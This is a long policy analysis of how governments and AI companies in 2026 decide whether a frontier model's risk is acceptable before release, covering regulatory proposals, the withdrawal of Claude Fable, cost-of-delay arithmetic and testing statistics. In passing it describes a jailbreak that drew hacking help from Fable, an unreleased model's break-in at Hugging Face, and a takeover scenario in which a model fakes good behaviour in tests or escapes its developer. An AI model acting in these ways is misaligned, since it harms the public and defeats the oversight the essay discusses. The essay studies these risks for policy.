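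In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, as airliners do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that falls short. He previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a stricter law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities convinced him that the risks were now clear enough to regulate.

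Under his plan, a qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the company's accompanying proposal, would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

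Those figures determine which models need testing, but not which ones pass. The standard for blocking a release is "unacceptable risks" in Amodei's essay and a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" in the company's summary. The government would decide what these phrases mean in each case, and could then block the model and impose fines tied to the developer's worldwide revenue. Amodei wants legal protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would also limit this power to the four dangers, so a chatbot that discriminated against job applicants could pass.

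The aircraft comparison makes the plan sound stricter than it is. The Federal Aviation Administration has detailed published standards, including the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures, and Amodei has proposed an examiner without equivalent standards. The agency must also certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Amodei would make testing compulsory, but the government could block a model only if it found an unacceptable risk. A model could therefore probably go on sale after inconclusive tests, which would keep an airliner on the ground.

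### Hassabis and the standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the financial industry that polices Wall Street under a federal agency's supervision. Hassabis wanted the AI version to start work within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

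The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. AI companies would probably provide most of its money, because it would need to pay for scarce experts and a lot of computing power. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that concern national security.

A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored high enough on a set of benchmarks, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. The body would then test it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological attacks, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around its safeguards. It would update the tests about every three months at first. Developers would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to write tests that developers have never seen. This would help avoid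 the problem OpenAI had with ExploitBench.

At first, developers would submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and could still release a model that failed. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for this second stage.

Hassabis proposes a review period of "up to 30 days", which makes 30 days the maximum. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) instead describes the period as at least 30 days, which would let the reviewers take longer over a difficult model. A month is probably enough for automated tests and for experts to try to break the safeguards, but not for detecting slow harms such as a child's dependence on a chatbot.

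FINRA mainly supervises brokers and the firms they work for, and does not approve every investment before anyone can sell it. A compulsory test for every frontier model would give the AI body a power that FINRA mostly lacks.

Hassabis leaves the new body to set the pass mark. That is sensible for technical questions, such as which hacking test is hardest to cheat on, but a board of engineers has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Tech executives had proposed a similar plan for shared standard-setting to G7 leaders shortly before. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to agree only if they and civil society groups also had a role in the process.

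### OpenAI and evaluation by CAISI

OpenAI's blueprint, also from June 2026, gives the main role to an existing agency, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests frontier models, and OpenAI wants it to evaluate them before release. Private assessors would do further checks on developers, who would be liable for severe harms.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the CAISI requirement as a condition of release, but warns that it will be effective only if the agency has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. OpenAI alone brought four models to the point of a release decision between June and November 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of Astra. If five developers each did the same every six months, CAISI would have 40 models a year to examine. A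 team working without a break and spending 30 days on each model could examine about 12 a year, so the agency would need at least four such teams.

CAISI was in no condition to do that in June. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials had dismissed the agency's new head within days of hiring him. The rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos Preview appeared.

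A law that requires evaluation has to specify what happens when the evaluator runs out of time. If a model could go on sale unless the agency objected by a deadline, as drugs could in Kelsey's day, an overworked agency would approve models by default. Making models wait for approval would avoid this, but a shortage of staff would then keep safe models off the market. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, previously the Trump administration's AI czar, predicted long queues at "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences).

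The institute also questions OpenAI's reliance on private assessors, because an industry of them would have to start almost from nothing. It suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five frontier developers to cover. It considers liability the hardest part to define. OpenAI says companies should not have blanket protection from claims over severe harms, but lawmakers would still have to turn that principle into a rule a court could apply.

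### The releases of June and July 2026

While the companies were publishing these plans, the US government began to control releases without a new law from Congress.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up a partly classified, voluntary programme that let the government test developers' frontier models before release. Ball argued at the time that the programme would not stay voluntary and that the order in practice created a licensing system.

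Later that month a Commerce Department directive took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The two are versions of the same model. Fable, the version available to the public, had safeguards. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos, which lacked them, was too dangerous for general release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the government reportedly acted after warnings that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that gave users hacking help the model was supposed to refuse. Anthropic said it could in practice comply only by suspending Fable for every customer, including US citizens.

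Anthropic complied but disagreed. It accepted that people could jailbreak Fable, but said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It also said that Fable's safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model".

The government could have been applying any of several standards. If it required that nobody know a way around the safeguards, no developer could comply, by Anthropic's account, and the rule would work like the Delaney Clause. If it required better safeguards than those on models already for sale, Fable should have passed, by Anthropic's account.

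The government might instead have looked at the residual risk, which depends on both how often users get past the safeguards and what they can do once they have. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time on an old model and one time in twenty on a new one, but the new model can do a hundred times as much damage. The new model's expected harm is ten times greater, even though its safeguards fail a tenth as often. The government could therefore have accepted everything Anthropic said about Fable's safeguards and still withdrawn the model. That would have been a respectable reason for the directive, but outsiders could not know whether it was the actual one.

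The government next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 initially to a small set of American companies, and OpenAI agreed. The request wasn't binding, but the government had just shown with Fable what it was willing to do. Axios called the two interventions "improvised regulation" and reported that officials privately accepted that they could no longer leave AI entirely alone.

The government then let both models reach the public. On 9 July TechCrunch published an article about how little outsiders could learn of the way officials had evaluated and approved OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the article's headline as that same question, which a published standard would have answered. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic strengthened Fable's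 safeguards enough to satisfy the government or officials decided that their first reaction was too strict. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra raises a similar doubt because the company kept its pass mark private, but here the pass mark was kept private by a government with the power to withdraw other companies' products.

### Ball's criticism and his alternative

Ball wrote his essay in late June, when Fable was unavailable and GPT-5.6 was restricted. His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. He had heard that officials were working on a standard, but doubted it would be good because he knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. He also thought they might keep it secret, because the testing programme was classified.

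Ball objected to a system in which a company could not find out what it had to do to get permission. He did not think the government was wrong to act. He considered the dangers serious and blamed officials who had spent the previous year dismissing them.

He went too far in predicting that the government would refuse every general release until it had a standard, since the approvals came within weeks. But the approvals don't answer his criticism. A company that gets permission without learning why is hardly better placed to prepare its next model, and the public can't check whether the government treats rival companies alike.

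The episode is a strong argument against secret discretion but a much weaker one against outside approval. The Food and Drug Administration also exercises judgement without a single number for acceptable risk, but it tells companies which trials it expects and publishes its reasons when it approves a new drug. Officials in 2026 had a few weeks and little technical help, and they produced something closer to an emergency recall than to a drug approval.

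Ball proposes that the government license private auditors, much as it licenses accountants. The auditors would start by checking whether each developer follows its own safety framework. One auditor might specialise in hacking, another in biology and a third in how a company uses AI to do its own research. A government could require the largest developers to be certified, or it could reward certified developers by buying only from them or limiting their legal liability. Ball expects large businesses and insurers to avoid uncertified developers anyway.

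Ball prefers private auditors partly because they could pay higher salaries than the civil service and buy computing power quickly. He also thinks foreign governments would trust them more than a US government body. The auditors would examine the company as a whole instead of approving one model at a time. Ball expects that developers may eventually update their models every day or adapt them to each user, which would leave no single release to approve. Unlike approval at release, auditing the company would also cover internal use and research models, such as the one mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

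Ball concedes that his auditors would at first only hold companies to their own rules. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the developers are closest to knowing how, and that auditors would learn enough over a few years to help write a common one. This is a fair defence of the plan as a starting point. At that stage, an auditor could have told the public whether OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra to the same pass mark, but not whether the pass mark was high enough.

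Ball was not a neutral party, since he disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and had a connection with Fathom, an organisation that supports private auditing of this kind. But his proposal would also burden OpenAI, and American policy has since moved towards it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

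### What European and Californian law requires

The laws already in force require much less of developers than the US government asked of them that summer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and carry them out. Such laws leave the release decision with the company.

The European Union comes closest to asking how much risk is acceptable. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how they can do so. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

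A company that signs the Code must define and justify its own criteria for accepting each systemic risk. It will normally set tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also allow a safety margin, and it may go ahead only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, with its "acceptable levels" of risk and its safety margin, is partly a response to these rules.

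The Code requires companies to state their criteria, which is better than leaving them unwritten. But two companies could set very different limits and both comply, as long as each justified its limits well enough. One might withhold any model that could guide a novice through making a known virus, while the other might release a similar model with filters.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, and for companies that have signed the Code, it focuses on whether they follow it. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company gives the AI Office a report on each model at about the time of release, but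 doesn't have to wait for an answer. The office therefore usually checks a company's decision after the company has made it. An official who finds the company's criteria too lax has to argue that they were badly justified, because the law sets no acceptable level of risk to compare them with.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has looser requirements for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

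According to a California Assembly analysis, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of contribution, such as when the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escapes its developer's control.

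This definition specifies which disasters a developer must plan for, but not how unlikely it must make them. A developer could publish and follow a framework that tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster and still comply with SB 53. The framework would attract criticism, which publication is meant to allow, but California could not block the model merely because the framework accepted too much risk.

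### The federal bills

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, but it had three serious proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and all would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe these main differences:

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Before release | Distinctive features |
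|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluation, with a government power to block | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developer needs approval | A full licensing system for advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Rep. Don Beyer | Evaluation, with a government power to block | Puts government evaluators inside companies; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow; makes developers liable when models take unintended actions that harm others |

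The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. The July version required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original draft would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

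Only the MONITOR Act is built around approval before release. If the evidence about a new model were inconclusive, the developer would have to wait for approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the same model unless the government made a case for blocking it. Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law. It would also give Congress a chance to fix that practice's main fault by making the regulator publish its requirements and explain its decisions.

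The SAFE AI Act would regulate the companies more closely than either of the others, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about five months, so companies could release several generations of models before then.

As described here, none of the three proposals states an acceptable level of risk. They establish who examines a model and who can stop its release, but leave the regulator to decide when to stop it. Congress could reasonably prefer that, since any figure it wrote into law would be hard to change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also spent years developing its safety goals after Congress gave it the power to license reactors. But a regulator that never sets an acceptable level of risk would be making the same unexplained judgements as the officials who dealt with Fable.

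### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained and published a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Its figures are the most precise of the federal proposals. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

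Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

To block the model, the Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal court and make its own detailed case, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Officials would also have to show that nothing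 short of a blocking order could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

This puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the government, and the standard of proof is high. Even the lower standard in the benzene case delayed a safety rule until 1987. Under Anthropic's draft, the government might well have failed to get an order against Fable. A jailbreak that helps users with hacking is worrying, but a judge would have wanted the government to identify an imminent billion-dollar attack.

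Anthropic had reason to want such protection, because the government had withdrawn the company's flagship model on grounds it disputed, and a court hearing would have forced officials to explain themselves. Hashim, who is highly critical of the draft, also says it was written by a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. He credits the draft with good security rules and with covering containment failures, which the FRONTIER Act handled less well.

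But the draft is weaker than what Anthropic proposed in June. The company wanted the government to be able to stop models that posed a "significant" risk of catastrophe, even if it was not imminent. It also wanted governments to help set standards for evaluators. Under the October draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, though Anthropic had said in June that Congress should do this only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposal.

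*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety campaigners reacted angrily to the bill and that the company promised changes. In November, Amodei outlined a more ambitious law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He wrote that good choices could make the risks "very small", but did not say how small a law should require them to be.

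Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by saying they came directly from California law. They did, but California uses them to define which disasters a company has to plan for, including remote ones. Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may step in, and also requires the danger to be imminent, so the government could not act until a disaster was close.

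Britain's limit for accidents that kill 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year, so a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing one would exceed the limit five times over. An American judge might still not call that risk imminent, and the draft's figures would not settle the question. Cimino has said that it may be time to reconsider the thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to 10 would extend the law to smaller disasters, but the law would still not specify how likely a disaster has to be.

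## The view that benefits and the cost of delay must be weighed

Anthropic's draft bill would make a judge consider what users and the public lose when the government blocks a model. Some people think every release decision should take that loss into account. In their view, whether any level of risk is acceptable depends on the model's benefits. A 1% chance of a serious cyberattack might be worth taking for a model that finds treatments for several cancers, while a far smaller chance would be too much for one that only writes better advertisements.

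Delaying a model's release can also lead to deaths. If a model could help doctors save 40 people a month by catching a disease earlier, a three-month delay would lead to 120 deaths, but nobody could identify the people the model would have saved. If the same model helped a criminal kill ten people, it would be easier to identify the victims and whoever released the model. Companies and officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious, a complaint that critics of slow drug approval have made for decades.

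### What people lose when a model is unavailable

*Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with a former chief security officer of Facebook, held days after the government took Fable off the market. Stamos said that in 2025 AI models became better than people at finding software flaws, and that attackers already use models anyone can get. The few human specialists he would still choose over a model can take weeks or months to find one flaw. Defenders therefore need AI to find flaws before attackers do, and to detect and respond to attacks quickly. Stamos thought Fable was promising for detecting and responding to attacks.

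Withdrawing a model can do much more harm than releasing it late. When the government withdrew Fable, the model had been on sale for only about a week, so few companies depended on it. Stamos thinks that if the government had withdrawn Anthropic's widely used Opus 4.8 instead, company systems would have failed all over the world.

Stamos works for an AI security start-up, so he has a commercial interest in access to good models. But governments also worry about losing access. Fortune reported in August that Britain was assessing what it would lose without the best American models, partly because of what had happened to Fable. Britain feared that even a brief delay could hurt productivity and leave British companies more exposed to attacks that use AI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can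 give defenders an advantage before attackers catch up.

Delay can also slow research on AI. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro argues that more capable models would give researchers better tools for testing safeguards and studying how AI systems work. Castro was objecting to slower development, but his argument also applies to delayed release, because most outside researchers can use only the models that companies make available.

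David Sacks adds that delay could put the United States behind China, which he says will not hold back its own models for approval. He also considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Jeremy Kahn of Fortune replies that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material, and that some Chinese AI rules, such as those on labelling, are already stricter than American ones. Kahn's examples show that a country can regulate and still win a race, but not that delay is harmless. A one-month delay matters much more if the American lead is two months than if it is a year.

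These benefits, like the disasters, are mostly forecasts. Amodei wrote in August that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Anyone who demands hard evidence of harm before delaying a model should demand equally hard evidence for the cures it is supposed to bring.

### When another month of testing is worth it

On this view, a release is worth delaying only if another month of testing would lower the expected harm by more than the benefit lost in that month. The numbers below are invented.

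Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion cyberattack, and another month of testing would let the developer cut that to 1.5%. The reduction would prevent $50 million in expected damage (0.005 × $10 billion). If the month's delay would cost society $200 million in lost benefits, the developer should release the model now. Even testing that eliminated the risk would prevent only $200 million in expected damage, which equals the cost of the delay.

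If the attack would instead cost $100 billion, the same month of testing is worth $500 million and the developer should wait. With the same model and probabilities, the decision switches from releasing to waiting when the estimated cost of the attack passes $40 billion.

The developer has to ask the question again each month. Testing tends to find the easy problems first, so a second month might lower the chance only from 1.5% to 1.4%.

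| Cost of the attack | Value of the first month of testing | Value of the second month | Decision if each month's delay costs $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $10 million | Release now |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Wait one month |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $1 billion | Wait at least two months |

Nobody can reliably say which row is right for an attack that has never happened. Even OpenAI's documents set very different thresholds for severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework sets it at $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework sets it at hundreds of billions of dollars, or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. In the example, the first month of testing would be worth $5 million if the attack caused $1 billion in losses, and $1 billion if it caused $200 billion.

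The table is based on the assumption that the model is worth releasing at some point, which may be false. In the $100 billion case, a 1.5% chance of an attack remains after the first month, so the expected harm is $1.5 billion. If the model will be on sale for only six months before a better one replaces it, its total benefit is $1.2 billion, less than the expected harm. The developer should then not release it until it has stronger safeguards, even if more testing would achieve nothing.

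The comparison also has to count what society loses from a delay, not what the company loses. Fortune reported that Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in August, or more than $5 billion a month. A month's delay to a new model costs society much less than that, because customers can keep using the old one or buy a rival's. A company that counted all its own lost sales would overestimate the cost of waiting and release too early.

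Developers also have options between full release and delay. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. A developer could give the model to hospitals and banks for defensive work while continuing to test it. If this limited release captured $160 million of the $200 million monthly benefit at little risk, delaying general release would cost only $40 million a month. The delay would then make sense even if the risk were the $10 billion attack.

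Britain's "gross disproportion" test would favour waiting more than this rule, which treats a dollar of lost benefit as equal to a dollar of expected harm. Under the British test, a developer that refused to spend $200 million to avoid $50 million of harm could not be sure that a court would find a cost of four times the harm grossly disproportionate.

### The case against delaying public release

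The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in its note *Beware delaying public deployment* that keeping a model from the public may increase the danger. When the note appeared, the public still had no access to Mythos, whose first version Anthropic's staff had begun using about four months earlier, on 24 February 2026.

The note is mainly about an AI system seizing power, either for its own ends or for a few people who control it. In its scenario, a company uses a model internally for AI research, and that model helps build a more capable one. The takeover might come only after the company releases the more capable model, but a check just before public release would come too late. By then the earlier model will already have shaped its successor's goals, and the successor may be able to fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to restrain it, or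 escape from the company.

Meanwhile, the delay widens the gap between the AI a company has and the AI everyone else has seen. The public and the government have less time to understand and react to new abilities, outside researchers have worse models to study, and power becomes concentrated in the company. According to the note, giving selected partners access probably doesn't solve this, because it does little for public awareness. The note recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It suggests that companies with models that can nearly automate AI research should release them before using them for that research.

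The author expects delay to reduce misuse in the short term, but considers its effect over a few years unclear and its long-term effect probably bad. Rivals can also use a released model to speed up their own research or train on its outputs, which may be the biggest drawback of early release. The author thinks the benefits of early release outweigh these drawbacks, but is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do more harm than good.

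The break-in at Hugging Face, carried out mainly by a model that OpenAI never planned to release, supports the note's point about internal use. It is a reason to control what companies do with unreleased models, but not by itself a reason to release them sooner. A company can also tell the public what a model can do without offering it for sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This gives people some of the warning the note calls for, although they have to trust the company's account.

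Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. By the note's reasoning, the pause helps only if the company also slows its development and internal use of such models. If staff keep using them at full speed to build the next generation, the pause will widen the gap.

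### The argument from marginal risk

Stamos also objected to the withdrawal of Fable on the grounds that other models would give the same help. He said that what Amazon's researchers got by bypassing Fable's filter was also available from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus models and some Chinese models, in some cases with no filter to bypass. If he was right, a criminal who lost access to Fable could have quickly switched to another model. The government would then have prevented almost no harm, even though defenders lost Fable's benefits.

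This argument from marginal risk applies the cost-of-delay rule. If attackers already have something equally good, holding a model back doesn't lower the expected harm, so any benefit lost by waiting justifies release. The argument is strongest when the alternative has public weights, because no government can withdraw those. On the day Stamos spoke, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.2, which he said was only a couple of percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on a range of coding tasks.

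But Stamos's point about Fable applies only to the jailbreak that Amazon had found, which produced individual flaws and some code demonstrating them. Stamos considers Mythos, the version without Fable's safeguards, especially good at writing complete, working attacks. If someone had later found a way to unlock that ability in Fable, the other models would not have been a full substitute. So although the known jailbreak probably added little risk, how much risk Fable itself added depended on how likely someone was to find a better jailbreak.

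A developer also can't fairly compare its model's risks with those of rival models but its benefits with a world that has no AI. If rival models make Fable's dangers unimportant, they may make its benefits unimportant too. This only partly weakens Stamos's argument, because he valued Fable for building automated defences as well as for finding flaws, which he says many models can do.

Marginal risk also changes over time. Stamos expected Chinese models with public weights to be much more capable than Mythos within a year. If he is right, holding Mythos back gives defenders at most a year, which is of little use unless they fix flaws in that time. He wanted much faster access for defenders and written rules against models that can produce complete attacks.

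### When a rival releases first

OpenAI made marginal risk part of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards more protective, presumably than the other developer's.

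OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it classified Astra as Critical. The clause may not last, however. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

Anthropic changed its whole policy for a similar reason. According to GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company dropped that general promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic (2026) still listed the policy's July version as current on 2 December.

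Anthropic's policy now commits it to a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the policy's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to address. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

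If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how that comparison affected the decision. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the case for a dangerous model that adds little danger as pointing to worse competitors.

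Each company can point to the others to justify weaker safeguards, even as the total risk rises. For example, one developer's filter might block 99% of dangerous requests when a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 90%. If the first developer then loosens its filter to 95%, the filter is still stricter than the rival's but lets through five times as many dangerous requests as before. A third company can then cite both when it loosens its own. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared.

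Defenders of these clauses reply that one company's restraint can't solve the problem. If criminals will just use the model with the weakest safeguards, they argue, a stricter filter elsewhere annoys honest customers and protects nobody. A careful developer that falls behind also loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a reasonable argument about what one company should do, provided that attackers can switch so easily, but it doesn't make the resulting risk acceptable. A total risk that is far too high is unacceptable even if ten companies each add only a little to it and none of them can fix it alone.

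OpenAI's framework offers a partial remedy. For known biological and chemical weapons, it compares the help a model provides with the help available from tools in 2021. A rival's new model therefore can't make OpenAI's look less capable, though OpenAI could still loosen its safeguards in response. To stop the total risk from rising, a government would have to limit the combined risk from all models, much as American pesticide law limits the combined risk from residues.

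### Where weighing breaks down

Publishing a model's weights makes a mistake permanent, but the rule still works if the estimate of severity accounts for this. Suppose an attack would cost $100 billion if nobody intervened, and the developer of a hosted model would notice in time to prevent 80% of the damage. The remaining loss is $20 billion, so the first month of testing is worth $100 million, and the developer should release the model now. If the developer planned to publish the weights instead, nobody could intervene, so the testing would be worth the full $500 million and the developer should wait.

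The permanence of releasing a model's weights publicly also has benefits. After Fable was withdrawn, Stamos expected companies to keep a model with public weights as a backup, because no government could take it away from them.

The rule works much less well for a disaster that nobody could recover from. If each release had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one over 50 releases would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Each release might look worthwhile on its own, but a society that kept accepting such risks would probably not survive for long.

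Even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction can outweigh everything else in the calculation. At the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would cost £8,000 trillion. A month of testing that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth £8 billion, enough to justify delaying almost any model. Anyone who could plausibly argue that another month of testing would lower the chance by the same amount could delay it again.

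Castro refuses to estimate the probability of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at greater than 10%. The Center for Data Innovation article argues that no historical record or empirical model supports such a figure. The criticism is fair, but leaving extinction out of the calculation has the same effect as setting its probability at zero, and no record supports zero either. Either guess settles the decision before anyone has weighed anything else.

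The rule also adds up gains and losses as though they all belonged to one person. In the $10 billion example, releasing the model immediately leaves society $150 million better off on average than waiting. But the benefits might go to software companies while the losses fall on hospital patients who have never used the model. Economists sometimes defend such a result by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the patients remain worse off unless somebody actually compensates them.

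HSE deals with this by setting limits on risk before it weighs costs and benefits, with a stricter limit for risks imposed on the public. A government that did the same for AI would have to accept that some levels of risk are unacceptable by themselves, but it could still use the cost-of-delay rule for models that met the limit. If it allowed at most a 1% chance of a $10 billion attack, the model in the example, which has a 2% chance, would stay off the market even though another month of testing would cost four times what it was worth.

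## Whether the risk can be measured well enough to apply any standard

The 2% in that example is invented, and a real developer would have to estimate the figure. Every view of acceptable risk assumes that someone can do this, at least roughly. A limit is useless without an estimate to compare with it, a company can't prove that a risk is small without measuring it, and nobody can weigh a model's benefits against a danger of unknown size. Most of the available evidence comes from tests.

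### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model passes all n of its tests. If its chance of failing any one test is p, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p for which the model would pass every test less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is therefore the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

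Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. After n independent tests with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail 300 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure, which would cost $300 million at $10 a test. If the model failed once, the developer would need about 47 million tests.

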